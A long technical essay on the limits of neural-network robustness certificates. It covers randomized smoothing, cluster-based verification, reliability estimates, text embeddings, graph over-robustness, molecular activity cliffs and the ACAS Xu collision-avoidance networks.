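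Half the separation between classes was also a poor guide to how much noise to use in training. On a two-dimensional dataset where half the separation was 0.004, training with noise of 0.007 gave the best accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10, where it was 0.106, the best noise level was about 0.01.

### A different radius for each input

No single radius suits every input. If the true class in the four-point example changes at 0.3, the input 0.2 is 0.1 from the change and the input 0 is 0.3 from it. With a radius of 0.2, the ball around 0.2 includes part of class B, while the ball around 0 covers only two thirds of the safe distance. A radius based on the smallest separation between classes is too small for most inputs. In SVHN that separation is 0.094, while the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.264.

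Several training methods therefore set a radius for each example. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two of them, Max-Margin Adversarial training and Customized Adversarial Training. According to the survey, examples lie at different distances from the classifier's boundary, so a large fixed radius causes errors on those close to it.

Certificates can also have individual radii. A Lipschitz certificate already does, since m/L depends on the margin at the input. Another example is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the two most common answers have shares p₁ and p₂, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the L2 radius is

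(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32, and shares of 99% and 1% give 0.58. Since the shares are estimates from a sample, the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

More noise allows larger radii but obscures the image, so any fixed σ favours some inputs over others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that σ can vary between inputs if it stays constant within each certified region, and reports good results at both small and large radii. *RRISE* (2026) reduces computation by training a second network to estimate the result of the noisy votes in a single pass instead of through repeated evaluations.

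All of these radii depend on the network's decision boundary rather than the true one. In the four-point example, the nearest-class classifier gives the same output from 0 up to 0.5, so its radius at the input 0 is almost 0.5, even if the true class changes at 0.3. Matching the radius to the true labelling requires information from outside the network, such as people's judgements of altered images or a physical limit on how fast a quantity can change.

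### Regions built from clusters

Some methods use proximity to make claims about regions larger than the balls around individual test inputs. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups labelled inputs into clusters of nearby points, and splits any cluster with more than one label until every cluster has only one. It then draws a ball around each cluster's centre, with a radius equal to the members' average distance from the centre. Its main hypothesis is that every input in this ball has the cluster's label as its true class. For each other label, the verifier Reluplex then searches the ball for an input where the network scores that label higher than the cluster's label.

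They tried this on one of the networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. From about 2.66 million labelled inputs, they obtained 7,100 clusters with more than one member and checked the 40 densest. Reluplex proved that the network gave the same answer throughout the region it checked for 18 clusters, and domain experts confirmed that these were safe. It ruled out only some of the wrong labels for nine more clusters, timed out on three, and found counterexamples in six. When the researchers restricted the search to realistic combinations of headings and speeds, four of the six still had counterexamples, which the experts judged real but unimportant borderline errors. On MNIST, none of the ten densest clusters passed.

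Gopinath and colleagues built the ACAS Xu clusters with L2 distance, but Reluplex could only handle L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, so the proofs cover smaller regions than the clusters. With five inputs, an L1 ball has only about 5% of the volume of the L2 ball with the same radius.

If a region contained two true classes, a proof that the network gives the same answer throughout the region would also prove that it misclassifies some inputs. A network that classified both classes correctly would fail verification, and the verifier would report one of its correct answers as a counterexample. Even the centre of the region may have the wrong label, because it is an average of the cluster's members, not a labelled example. Suppose a cluster consists of two class A inputs at 0 and 0.2, and class B occupies the interval from 0.08 to 0.12. The centre, 0.1, is then in class B.

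Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that it can arise when the training data are not representative. They show that the network gives one label throughout a region and conclude that their hypothesis about the true label holds, but this doesn't follow, because the proof never uses the true labels of the points in between. The error matters in practice because Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest using the verified regions as guards while a system is running. If a region contained two classes, a guard based on it would mark some wrong answers as reliable.

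### Reliability estimates from balls and cells

An assessor can also use the proximity assumption to estimate from certificates how often a network will fail. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, give a one-dimensional example. If inputs are uniform and certified balls around correctly classified inputs cover 95% of the line, the error rate is at most 5%. This assumes that every point in a ball has the same true class as its centre. If the true class differs from the centre's on 2% of the line, within those balls, the error rate could be as high as 7%. The paper lists this assumption and has the assessor state a probability that the bound holds, but it leaves open how to arrive at that probability.

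Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the whole input space into cells small enough, they assume, to contain one class each. They estimate the overall failure rate as

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. In their main example the inputs are points in a unit square. They estimated r as 0.004013 from the data and used 62,500 square cells with sides of 0.004.

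Each cell takes its label from the data points in it. If the points have different labels, the method conservatively counts the whole cell as a failure. If the cell has no points, its label is the network's most common answer there, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell gets a failure rate of zero. Siedel and colleagues report 4,674 points for what appears to be the same dataset, which would leave at least 92% of the cells empty.

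The published results suggest that this matters. In one example, the estimated failure rate was 0.49%, although the network got 1.8% of test points wrong. In another example with sparse data, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error was 8%. With denser data the figures were much closer, at 0.52% and 0.79%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness, but letting a network label the empty cells would also produce low estimates.

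If a cell contains two classes but its data points come from only one, the estimated failure rate can be too high or too low. Suppose half of a cell is in class A and half in class B, but its only data point is in class A. A network that classifies both halves correctly gets an estimated failure rate of 50% when its true rate is zero, while one that predicts A throughout the cell gets an estimate of zero when its true rate is 50%.

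Smaller cells would make this rarer but can't eliminate it, because the cells cover a connected square that contains both classes. Unless the class boundary follows the grid lines, it has to pass through some cells. A boundary from one side of the square to the other would cross at least 250 cells, or 0.4% of the total, which is close to the method's estimated failure rate.

The input space of images is too large to cover. Dividing each of MNIST's 784 pixels into ten brightness ranges would give 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers, divide that smaller space into cells and examine only the most probable ones. Within those cells they test balls in pixel space, with a radius based on the measured separation between classes. For MNIST, half the separation is 0.369, but people already read some digits altered by 0.3 as different digits.

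## Text, graphs and molecules

A pixel can change imperceptibly, but the smallest possible change to a sentence is one character, and to a graph, one edge. Researchers usually measure the distance between such discrete inputs by counting edits, or by converting each input to a vector and comparing the vectors. With either method, inputs from different classes can be close together.

A user can ask a chatbot the same thing with "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", although the two questions share only the word "a". Adding "no" before "pain when straightening knee" is a single edit, but it reverses what the patient reports. A sequence of single-word edits can turn any sentence into any other, so by the chain argument some of those edits must change the class.

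### Sentences as vectors

A sentence embedding is a function E that turns a sentence s into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train E to give nearby vectors to sentences with similar meanings. A classifier N takes the vector as input, so the whole system computes N(E(s)). A verifier can draw a ball around E(s) and prove that N gives the same answer throughout the ball, without analysing E.

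The resulting certificate applies to vectors, but the engineer wants a guarantee about sentences. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. Most vectors in a ball correspond to no sentence, and because the embedding E has no inverse, nobody can list the sentences that do fall inside. E may also map sentences with different meanings to nearby vectors.

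Their main example is a chatbot that must disclose that it isn't human when someone asks. A small classifier could recognise such questions and send them to a system with fixed replies. Suppose a verifier has certified a region around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" When Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase this sentence, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't about what the chatbot is. If its vector lies in the certified region, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will treat it as an identity question, an invariance error like those on the redrawn digits.

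Here the error is only a nuisance, since the chatbot discloses its identity when nobody asked. If the region were instead certified as containing only questions that are safe to answer, the chatbot would answer any dangerous question inside it.

### Regions shaped by paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets: R-U-A-Robot, which has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask or may be asking whether the speaker is human, and another with 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. Their classifier was small, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units.

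The researchers first placed L∞ balls around the vectors of identity questions from R-U-A-Robot and of medical queries. At a radius of 0.005, a verifier certified 88.7% of the R-U-A-Robot balls and 97.9% of the medical ones. To check whether the balls contained other sentences, the researchers generated variants of the originals, for example by adding typos or deleting words. Only 1.95% of the R-U-A-Robot variants and 10 of the 11,209 medical variants fell inside a ball. Raising the radius to 0.05, which with 30 inputs multiplies a ball's volume by 10³⁰, captured 38% of the R-U-A-Robot variants and 28% of the medical ones, but the same verifier then certified none of the R-U-A-Robot balls and 5% of the medical ones.

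They instead draw a rotated box that closely fits the vectors of a sentence and several of its variants. For R-U-A-Robot, boxes around word-level variants had about the same average volume as balls of radius 0.05, but captured 47.7% of the generated sentences. A more precise verifier, Marabou, certified 11.7% of these boxes, compared with 1.8% of the balls. Adversarial training inside the boxes raised the certified share to 45.1%. For the medical data, with boxes around sentences that a language model had rewritten, the same kind of training raised the certified share from 61.6% to 82.2%.

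In their last experiments, Casadio and colleagues added Vicuna's rephrasings and removed variants whose vectors pointed too far away from the original's direction. Marabou certified 21.9% of the R-U-A-Robot boxes and 73.5% of the medical ones. The certified boxes contained 21.7% and 70.6% of the generated sentences, respectively. These figures are weak evidence about new sentences, because the generated sentences are probably the same variants used to draw the boxes, which the boxes necessarily contain. The total number of sentences matches the number of variants generated for drawing the boxes.

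The researchers define the embedding error as the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from another class. They generated variants of sentences from the other class and checked whether any fell into a certified box. In the worst result, 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained such a sentence, and none of the medical boxes did. The 3,400 includes boxes that Marabou failed to certify. Among the roughly 744 certified boxes, the rate is 0.4%. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?"

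This test can't detect wrong sentences among the paraphrases used to draw the boxes, because it checks only variants of sentences from the other class. Two people judged 290 variants, including 50 Vicuna rephrasings from R-U-A-Robot. One considered the label wrong for 20% of those 50, and the other for 24%. Both thought one rephrasing was very similar in meaning but had changed class, because it turned a question about whether feelings would make "you" human into one about "it". With about four rephrasings per box, random errors at these rates would put a wrong sentence in more than half of the boxes.

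The true share may be much lower. The sample is small, the two judges often disagreed about which labels were wrong, and the similarity filter later removed a third of Vicuna's rephrasings of identity questions. Still, the reported 0.09% can't be taken as an estimate of how many boxes contain the wrong class.

### Edits of a single word

Whether a one-word edit changes the correct class depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues included negation among their edits for R-U-A-Robot, where "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about identity. They left negation out for the medical queries because it made the labels ambiguous. They also cite earlier work on entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where replacing "good" with "best" can change the answer.

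Filtering by vector similarity probably wouldn't solve this. The filter kept at least 98.7% of the word-level variants of identity questions with every embedding tested. This did little harm because negation rarely matters in that task, but the filter would probably also keep negated sentences in a task where negation reverses the class.

Contrast sets test for this weakness directly by pairing ordinary test examples with slightly edited versions that have a different correct answer. If a certified region contains both members of a pair, the classifier must be wrong on one of them. Verifiers can also check whether a model is too insensitive to changes in its input. Casadio and colleagues describe work by Welbl and others that verified that a model does not become more confident as words are deleted from its input.

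### Graphs with a known best classifier

In a citation network, papers are nodes and citations are the edges between them. A graph neural network classifies a node, for example by research topic, using the node's features and those of its neighbours. Robustness studies usually measure changes to the graph by the number of edges added or removed. People can't tell by looking at a large graph whether a node now belongs to another class, as they can when an image of a 3 has become an 8.

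Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by generating graphs from a known formula, the contextual stochastic block model. Each of 1,000 nodes gets one of two classes at random and 21 features, which are random numbers centred on its class's average. The two averages are K standard deviations of the noise apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative. Each pair of nodes gets an edge with probability 0.63% if their classes match and 0.15% if they differ. On average, a node has about three neighbours from its own class and fewer than one from the other, which imitates Cora, a real citation network.

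Because the formula is known, we can calculate the most likely class of a new node. An edge is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes, so each neighbour multiplies the odds of its own class by about 4.2. Suppose a node has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, and its features favour neither. The odds are 4.2², or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. If we add three edges to nodes in B, the node has four neighbours in B and three in A, and the odds become 4.2 to 1 in favour of B.

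Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs for each K and added a new node to each graph 1,000 times. They then connected the new node to extra nodes from the other class and checked whether its most likely class changed. A node's degree is its original number of edges. The last six columns show the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed with each number of added edges:

| K | Best accuracy without edges | Best accuracy with edges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Degree | Degree + 2 |
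|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3 | 35.9 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2 | 31.2 | 53.8 | 73.0 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 66.6 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 1.5 | 76.5% | 93.1% | 6.8 | 19.8 | 38.2 | 58.1 | 49.1 | 92.9 |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
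| 4.0 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 24.8 |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The 99.4% figure, for K = 1.0 and a budget of the degree plus two, follows almost directly from the size of the budget. After that many additions, neighbours from the other class outnumber the rest by at least two, so the edges favour the other class by at least 18 to 1. At K = 1.0, a node's features rarely outweigh that.

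Small budgets are more informative. At K = 1.0, one edge change alters the most likely class of 9.1% of nodes, and three alter it for 46.8%. A network that classified all these nodes correctly and was robust to any three edge changes would therefore disagree with the best classifier on 46.8% of the altered graphs.

### Over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues call a network over-robust at a node if its prediction matches the best classifier's on the original graph but stays the same after a change that alters the best classifier's prediction. They measure this by counting the edge changes a network withstands relative to each node's degree, then calculating the share of this robustness that lies beyond the point where the correct class changes. For nodes of equal degree, a network that withstands four changes when only three preserve the correct class has an over-robustness of 25%.

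All the graph neural networks tested were over-robust when the edges mattered. At K = 0.5, with as many changes allowed as the node had edges, 30.3% of the measured robustness of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common design, was over-robustness. That figure comes from an attack that connects the target node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features, without targeting the network's weaknesses. With Nettack, an attack designed to make the network misclassify nodes, the figure was 11.4%. Edge changes cannot alter the predictions of a network that ignores edges, so such a network is as over-robust as possible.

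Their remedy is label propagation, which repeatedly passes known labels along the edges and mixes them with the network's own predictions for unlabelled nodes. The best classifier uses the neighbours' known labels, but an ordinary graph neural network uses only their features when it classifies a new node. Adding label propagation to the GCN reduced its over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9%. It did not lower test accuracy, and it often improved the networks' adversarial robustness.

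The evidence from real graphs is indirect, since nobody knows the best classifier for them. On the citation network Cora-ML, most of a GCN's predictions stayed the same under more edge changes than the node had edges. For nodes with a single edge, the median was over ten changes. In the synthetic graphs with K up to 3, changing as many edges as a node has is enough, on average, to change its most likely class. Gosch and colleagues therefore suspect that the most robust predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust.

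Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on where the new edges come from. In the synthetic model, a node receives its class before its edges, so edges that an attacker adds later change the evidence about the class but not the class itself. A fraudulent account that befriends many honest users is still fraudulent, and a network should keep classifying it that way. If the new edges are genuine, they are real evidence about the class, and a network that doesn't use them will make more mistakes. The constant-in-the-ball definition therefore suits the fraud case, and the exact-in-the-ball definition suits genuine changes. Gosch and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness don't conflict when a new node joins the graph, if the best classifier is the standard of correctness.

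### Activity cliffs

Medicinal chemists often assume that similar molecules have similar effects, but exceptions are fairly common. *Advances in exploring activity cliffs* (Stumpfe, Hu and Bajorath, 2020) defines such an exception, called an activity cliff, as a pair of structurally similar compounds with a large difference in potency against a given target, usually a protein.

*From Enzyme to Parasite* reports one such pair from tests on an enzyme of the parasitic worm *Schistosoma mansoni*. Compound M2110 halves the enzyme's activity at 0.04 micromolar and M2152 does so at 2.56 micromolar, so M2110 is 64 times as potent, although the two differ by a single CH₂ group. Two other compounds in the study, M8214 and M8215, are mirror images of each other and halve the activity at 0.09 and 1.70 micromolar, respectively.

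Dablander, Hanser and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring QSAR Models for Activity-Cliff Prediction*, show a larger cliff between two compounds that inhibit factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. Adding one oxygen and one hydrogen atom increases potency almost a thousandfold. They explain that a small modification can change a molecule's three-dimensional shape, or change how or where it binds to the protein.

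Suppose a classifier is meant to label compounds as active if they work below 1 micromolar. M2110 meets this threshold and M2152 does not. If M2110 is correctly labelled active and its certificate covers the one-CH₂ difference between them, the classifier also labels M2152 active, which is wrong.

Chemists have not agreed on how similar two compounds must be, or how much their potency must differ, to form an activity cliff. Dablander and colleagues require that the two share a core and differ in one small part, with a hundredfold difference in potency, which would exclude the M2110 pair. By this definition, 8.9% of the matched pairs for factor Xa are cliffs, compared with 4.1% for the main protease of SARS-CoV-2 and 1.3% for the dopamine D2 receptor. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, which introduced the benchmark MoleculeACE, requires a tenfold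 difference and more than 90% similarity on at least one of three measures, which *GraphCliff* (2025) lists as the similarity of the molecules' substructures, core frameworks and text notation. Depending on the protein, 7% to 52% of compounds belong to at least one cliff.

### Predictions near a cliff

Models that predict potency tend to do badly on these compounds. Dablander and colleagues tested nine models and found that they missed most cliffs when the potency of both compounds was unknown, but did considerably better when one was known. They also review two earlier studies in which accuracy dropped on cliff compounds, even for deep networks. In one of these, the MoleculeACE study, simpler models using hand-designed molecular descriptions did better on those compounds than the deep networks. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) attributes an implicit smoothness bias to modern predictors,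 which inherit the idea that similar molecules have similar properties. If a model's predictions change slowly with structure, it must make a large error on at least one compound in a pair with similar structures and sufficiently different potencies.

MoleculeACE compares a model's error on cliff compounds with its error on the rest. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025) summarises the comparison as a "consistency rate", the percentage of datasets on which a statistical test finds no difference between the two errors. A model that predicts both groups equally poorly would also have a high rate, so a high rate does not prove that a model predicts cliff compounds well.

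Predicting where on a molecule a cliff will occur seems easier than predicting which change will cause it. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) describes a system that ranks the positions on a molecule where small changes are likely to have disproportionate effects. It scored 0.910 on a measure of its top three choices, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper concludes that using a model to choose the specific change is not tractable.

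### How the choice of distance changes the number of cliffs

In *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen ways of measuring the distance between molecules. Among 1,924 compounds tested against the SARS-CoV-2 protease, they counted as activity cliffs the pairs that were at least 90% similar but differed more than tenfold in potency. With the same compounds and potencies, one common distance gave 142 cliffs, another gave 752 and a third gave 7,903.

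They also divide the difference in potency, on a logarithmic scale, by the distance between the molecules, which gives the smallest Lipschitz constant that could fit that pair. A 64-fold difference is 1.8 on this scale, so the M2110 pair would have a slope of 18 at a distance of 0.1 but 6 at a distance of 0.3. With cut-offs of a tenfold difference and a distance of 0.1, every cliff has a slope above 10. A slope above 10 doesn't always mean a cliff, though the paper treats it as if it did. A thousandfold difference at a distance of 0.2 has a slope of 15, but it isn't a cliff because the distance is above the cut-off.

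Six of the fifteen distances use molecular fingerprints, which record the fragments that a molecule contains. All six were zero for every pair of molecules in the study that differed only in how their atoms were arranged in space, including mirror images. A model that receives only the fingerprint has to predict the same potency for both molecules in such a pair, however small the certified radius. MolFormer, a representation learned from molecules' text notation, did distinguish these pairs.

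Other evidence suggests that some roughness comes from the biology. Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues fitted a curve to the slopes in each dataset and measured its shape to judge how common extreme slopes were. For the SARS-CoV-2 protease, this measure reached 2.00, the value expected for a smooth random landscape, with eleven of the fifteen distances. For the dopamine D2 receptor, the highest value was 1.91. They conclude that D2 is intrinsically rougher, perhaps because the receptor is flexible and a small change in a molecule can shift it between active and inactive states.

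This conclusion is plausible but not firmly established. D2 also had the lowest average slope of the three targets, and it had the smallest share of hundredfold cliffs in Dablander and colleagues' nearly identical dataset. Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues add that the D2 measurements come from many laboratories, so some of the roughness could be due to differences between experiments.

### Whether the distance or the domain is at fault

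A distance that uses the correct class can always separate two inputs from different classes, as the odd-or-even distance does for parity. Failing to separate them is therefore a flaw in a distance only if a better one could do so without using the correct class.

For text, this is often possible. Anyone can tell that enjoying a conversation is different from asking whether the speaker is human, so an embedding that puts the two sentences close together fails to represent this difference. The same is true of "pain" and "no pain". But no embedding can resolve the two judges' disagreement about which rephrasings still require disclosure, because those sentences may not have a single correct class.

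Graphs have both problems. A fixed budget of edges is a poor distance because three new edges can outweigh all the existing edges of a node with few neighbours but barely affect a node with a hundred. Dividing by the degree corrects for this, but at K = 1.0, a single edge still changes the most likely class of one node in eleven, because the evidence about these nodes is almost evenly balanced.

Molecules are the clearest case of a domain where the correct output can change sharply between similar inputs. A better representation can separate mirror images, but M2110 and M2152 are almost the same molecule. Moving them far apart would help with this enzyme but could be unnecessary for another protein that responds to both in the same way. A purely structural distance stays the same even though potency varies from protein to protein. For the worm enzyme, a correct certificate for M2110 would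 therefore need a radius too small to include the change of one CH₂ group. A radius that small would also exclude most of the other molecules a chemist might want to try next.

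## Jumps in the domain being modelled

Chemists seldom know in advance where an activity cliff lies. In engineered systems the correct output can also jump, but people often know where because a regulation, equation or table specifies the location. They can then check that a certified ball contains no jumps instead of assuming it.

### Four sources of jumps

At a class boundary, only the label jumps, as when a handwritten 3 gradually turns into an 8.

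Limits set by rule also make the true label jump as a quantity changes gradually, but people choose where the jump occurs. In the earlier example of an alarm that should sound above 90 °C, the machine is in almost the same state at 89.9 °C as at 90.1 °C. If its owners lowered the limit to 85 °C, the true labels for temperatures between 85 °C and 90 °C would change without any change in the machine.

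When a physical system changes regime, its behaviour changes abruptly. A falling ball reverses its velocity when it hits the floor. An oscillation slowly dies out if the damping is slightly positive but grows if it is slightly negative.

Some decisions have to switch abruptly because the options between two good ones are bad. A driver can pass an obstacle on the left or right, but steering midway between the two would hit it. As the obstacle moves across the driver's path, the better side changes at some point.

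Mistakes near these jumps differ in how much harm they do. Where a decision switches, both options are about equally good, so picking the slightly worse one does little harm if the driver sticks to it. A limit set by rule usually leaves some margin before anything fails, but a change of regime may leave none.

### Fitting a jump with a continuous score

A ReLU network's scores are continuous, so they cannot copy a jump exactly. Suppose the target is 0 to the left of some point and J to its right, and the network's output F has Lipschitz constant L. Let η be the largest acceptable error, with η less than J/2. Let p be the last point left of the jump where the error is acceptable, and q the first such point on the right. Then F(p) is at most η and F(q) is at least J − η, so F rises by at least J − 2η between them. It can rise by at most L(q − p), and therefore

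q − p ≥ (J − 2η)/L.

The error exceeds η everywhere between p and q. With J = 1, η = 0.1 and L = 10, this zone is at least 0.08 wide, and more training data cannot make it narrower than that unless the network also becomes steeper. At L = 1,000 the minimum width falls to 0.0008, but a Lipschitz certificate for margin m has radius m/L, so the same margin certifies a radius only a hundredth as large.

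The bound applies only to the scores, so a rule that picks the largest score can still switch its label exactly where the correct class changes. This only requires two continuous scores to cross there. In the one-input network, the margin near the switch is 3x − 2, which passes gradually through zero at x = 2/3, while the label jumps from B to A. The theorem that a continuous classifier is constant does not apply to this network because its label is not a continuous function of the input, even though its scores are.

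The jump in the label limits the certified radius, which is below 0.034 at x = 0.7 and below 0.0034 at x = 0.67, and shrinks to zero at x = 2/3. A perfect classifier has the same limit where its own label switches, so a small radius near a boundary does not indicate a fault.

Contact between solid bodies is harder, because a robot that walks or grasps needs the predicted number and not just a label. For example, a network might have to predict a ball's velocity a hundredth of a second ahead from its current height. The ball is falling at 2 metres per second and rebounds at 80% of its speed, and gravity is ignored. A ball that starts above 20 millimetres doesn't reach the floor in that time and ends at −2 metres per second, while one that starts lower bounces and ends at +1.6. The velocity therefore jumps by 3.6 metres per second at 20 millimetres. If a continuous network's errors exceed 0.1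 metres per second only within a zone one millimetre wide, its slope must reach at least 3.4 metres per second per millimetre there. Inside the zone, the network predicts velocities such as zero, which the ball never has at the end of the step.

Predicting the ball's position avoids the jump. A ball that starts at 19 millimetres hits the floor just before the end and rises by 0.8 millimetres, while one that starts at 21 millimetres ends 1 millimetre above the floor. The final position has only a kink at a starting height of 20 millimetres. Real balls and floors also deform, so the velocity changes very quickly instead of instantly. The target is then continuous, but a network with a small Lipschitz constant fits a steep slope poorly, much as it does a jump.

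### Complete coverage without correctness

Robustness certificates can cover every possible input even though the network misclassifies some of them. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1, and the test points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. All eleven belong to class A, and a network that always outputs A gets a certificate of radius 0.05 at each, so the certificates together cover the whole interval. If the correct class is B between 0.44 and 0.46, the network is wrong on 2% of inputs, but testing it on the eleven points finds no errors because none of them lies in that range.

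A network that got the strip right would do worse in this test, because its answer would change inside the balls around 0.4 and 0.5. Random testing would need 149 points for a 95% chance of hitting the strip at least once, and more if the strip were thinner.

Smoothness could rule out the strip if the class depended on a quantity with a known maximum rate of change, as in the alarm example. Without such a bound, verifying the gaps between test points shows that the network gives the same answer there, but provides no evidence that the answer is correct.

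### The collision-avoidance table

The aircraft system ACAS Xu, which supplied the clusters for DeepSafe, is an unusual case because its designers wrote down the intended answers in a table. Every second, the system gives an unmanned aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no action), or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The table holds a score for each advisory at 120 million combinations of seven variables. These are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system picks the advisory with the highest score.

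The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to approximate it in about a thousandth of the space. Their first large network gave a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the table's points. To reduce computing time, they then split the task among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

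Nearby inputs can correspond to opposite turns. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Using Adaptive Mesh* lists one network's advisories for two fast aircraft 15,000 feet apart. With the other inputs fixed, the network advises a strong left turn at a bearing of 0.70 radians and a strong right turn at 0.90, about 11 degrees away, and averaging the two turns would mean flying straight.

The scores themselves also jump. If the aircraft is already acting on an advisory, and flying straight would bring the two aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other, the table adds a penalty to "clear of conflict" so that the alert doesn't end too early. In one slice of the table that Julian and colleagues plot, this score drops from about zero to −15 or lower at the edge of the penalised band. The small networks blurred the band, and the errors spread to other regions because a network uses the same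 weights for all of them.

Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output, using a formula for the aircraft's closest approach. In 10 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions fell from 1.85 to 1.56 per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. A further change to the training lowered the network's rate to 1.45.

However, a network should not copy every jump in the table. Between grid points the system uses the nearest entry, so scores can jump at the edge of any grid cell, even though the physical situation does not change abruptly there. The first large network had fewer near collisions than the version of the table it was trained on, 1.27 against 1.55 per 10,000. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's continuous scores, which smooth out these artefacts. The table is therefore an imperfect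 standard for safety, although it clearly defines what the designers specified.

### Local robustness of the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested one of the 45 networks at five arbitrary inputs. They required every advisory's score to change by less than a tolerance ε throughout a ball of radius 0.018 around each input. They regard this as requiring the network to behave smoothly, without spikes in its scores. The network failed at two of the five inputs with ε = 0.01, at one with ε = 0.02 and at none with ε = 0.03. The requirement would be wrong for the raw table at the edge of the penalised band, where the scores of a faithful copy have to jump.

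MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) varies only the speeds of the two aircraft, in an encounter where the intruder is directly to the left and the network advises a weak right turn. A verifier using linear bounds proves that the advisory stays the same for speed changes of up to 3%. At 8% its result is inconclusive, but a version with tighter bounds proves that the advisory still holds. At 25%, a search finds speeds at which the network outputs "clear of conflict". The exercise calls this change legitimate because a much slower intruder may pose no threat. That is plausible, but it does not check the lookup table's advisory for those speeds, so it does not establish whether the network changes its advisory at the right speeds.

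The companion exercise on global stability goes beyond single inputs by fixing the distance and speeds and letting both angles take every value. The program first tries to certify the whole range as one box. Whenever it fails, it halves the box and tries again, down to a minimum width of about 0.01 radians. It certified 99.01% of the area, and the rest is narrow bands where the advisory changes.

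Each box is labelled with the network's own output at its centre, so this is the same kind of coverage as in the strip example, on a larger scale. It shows precisely where the network switches from one advisory to another, but the certified area would be just as large if all the left-turn and right-turn advisories were swapped.

### Unsafe encounters in the closed loop

Even a network that copied the table perfectly could lead to a collision, because safety depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them. Analysing the network together with the aircraft's motion is called closed-loop verification. It now has an annual competition, which included four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026 (Sasaki, 2026).

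Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, made the system's task as easy as they could by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. They define a near collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation.

They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before feeding it to the network. The network then has only one answer per grid cell, and a computer can run it on each cell instead of analysing its layers. Starting from every possible near collision, they worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states whose advisories lead there. If a path reached back to a time before the intruder came within range, they replayed it on the original system without rounding. Within a minute they had found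 real failures. They describe four encounters:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came within range, but too late |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft had cleared the intruder's path, and the system turned it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept advising a right turn during the final seconds |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the bearing wrapped around |

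A jump does not explain the collision with the slow aircraft in the first row. The system ignores intruders more than 60,760 feet away, and Bak and Tran suggest extending that range. In the tail chase in the second row, the network advised a weak right turn for 47 consecutive seconds. This advice was harmful, so proving that it stayed constant would not have helped.

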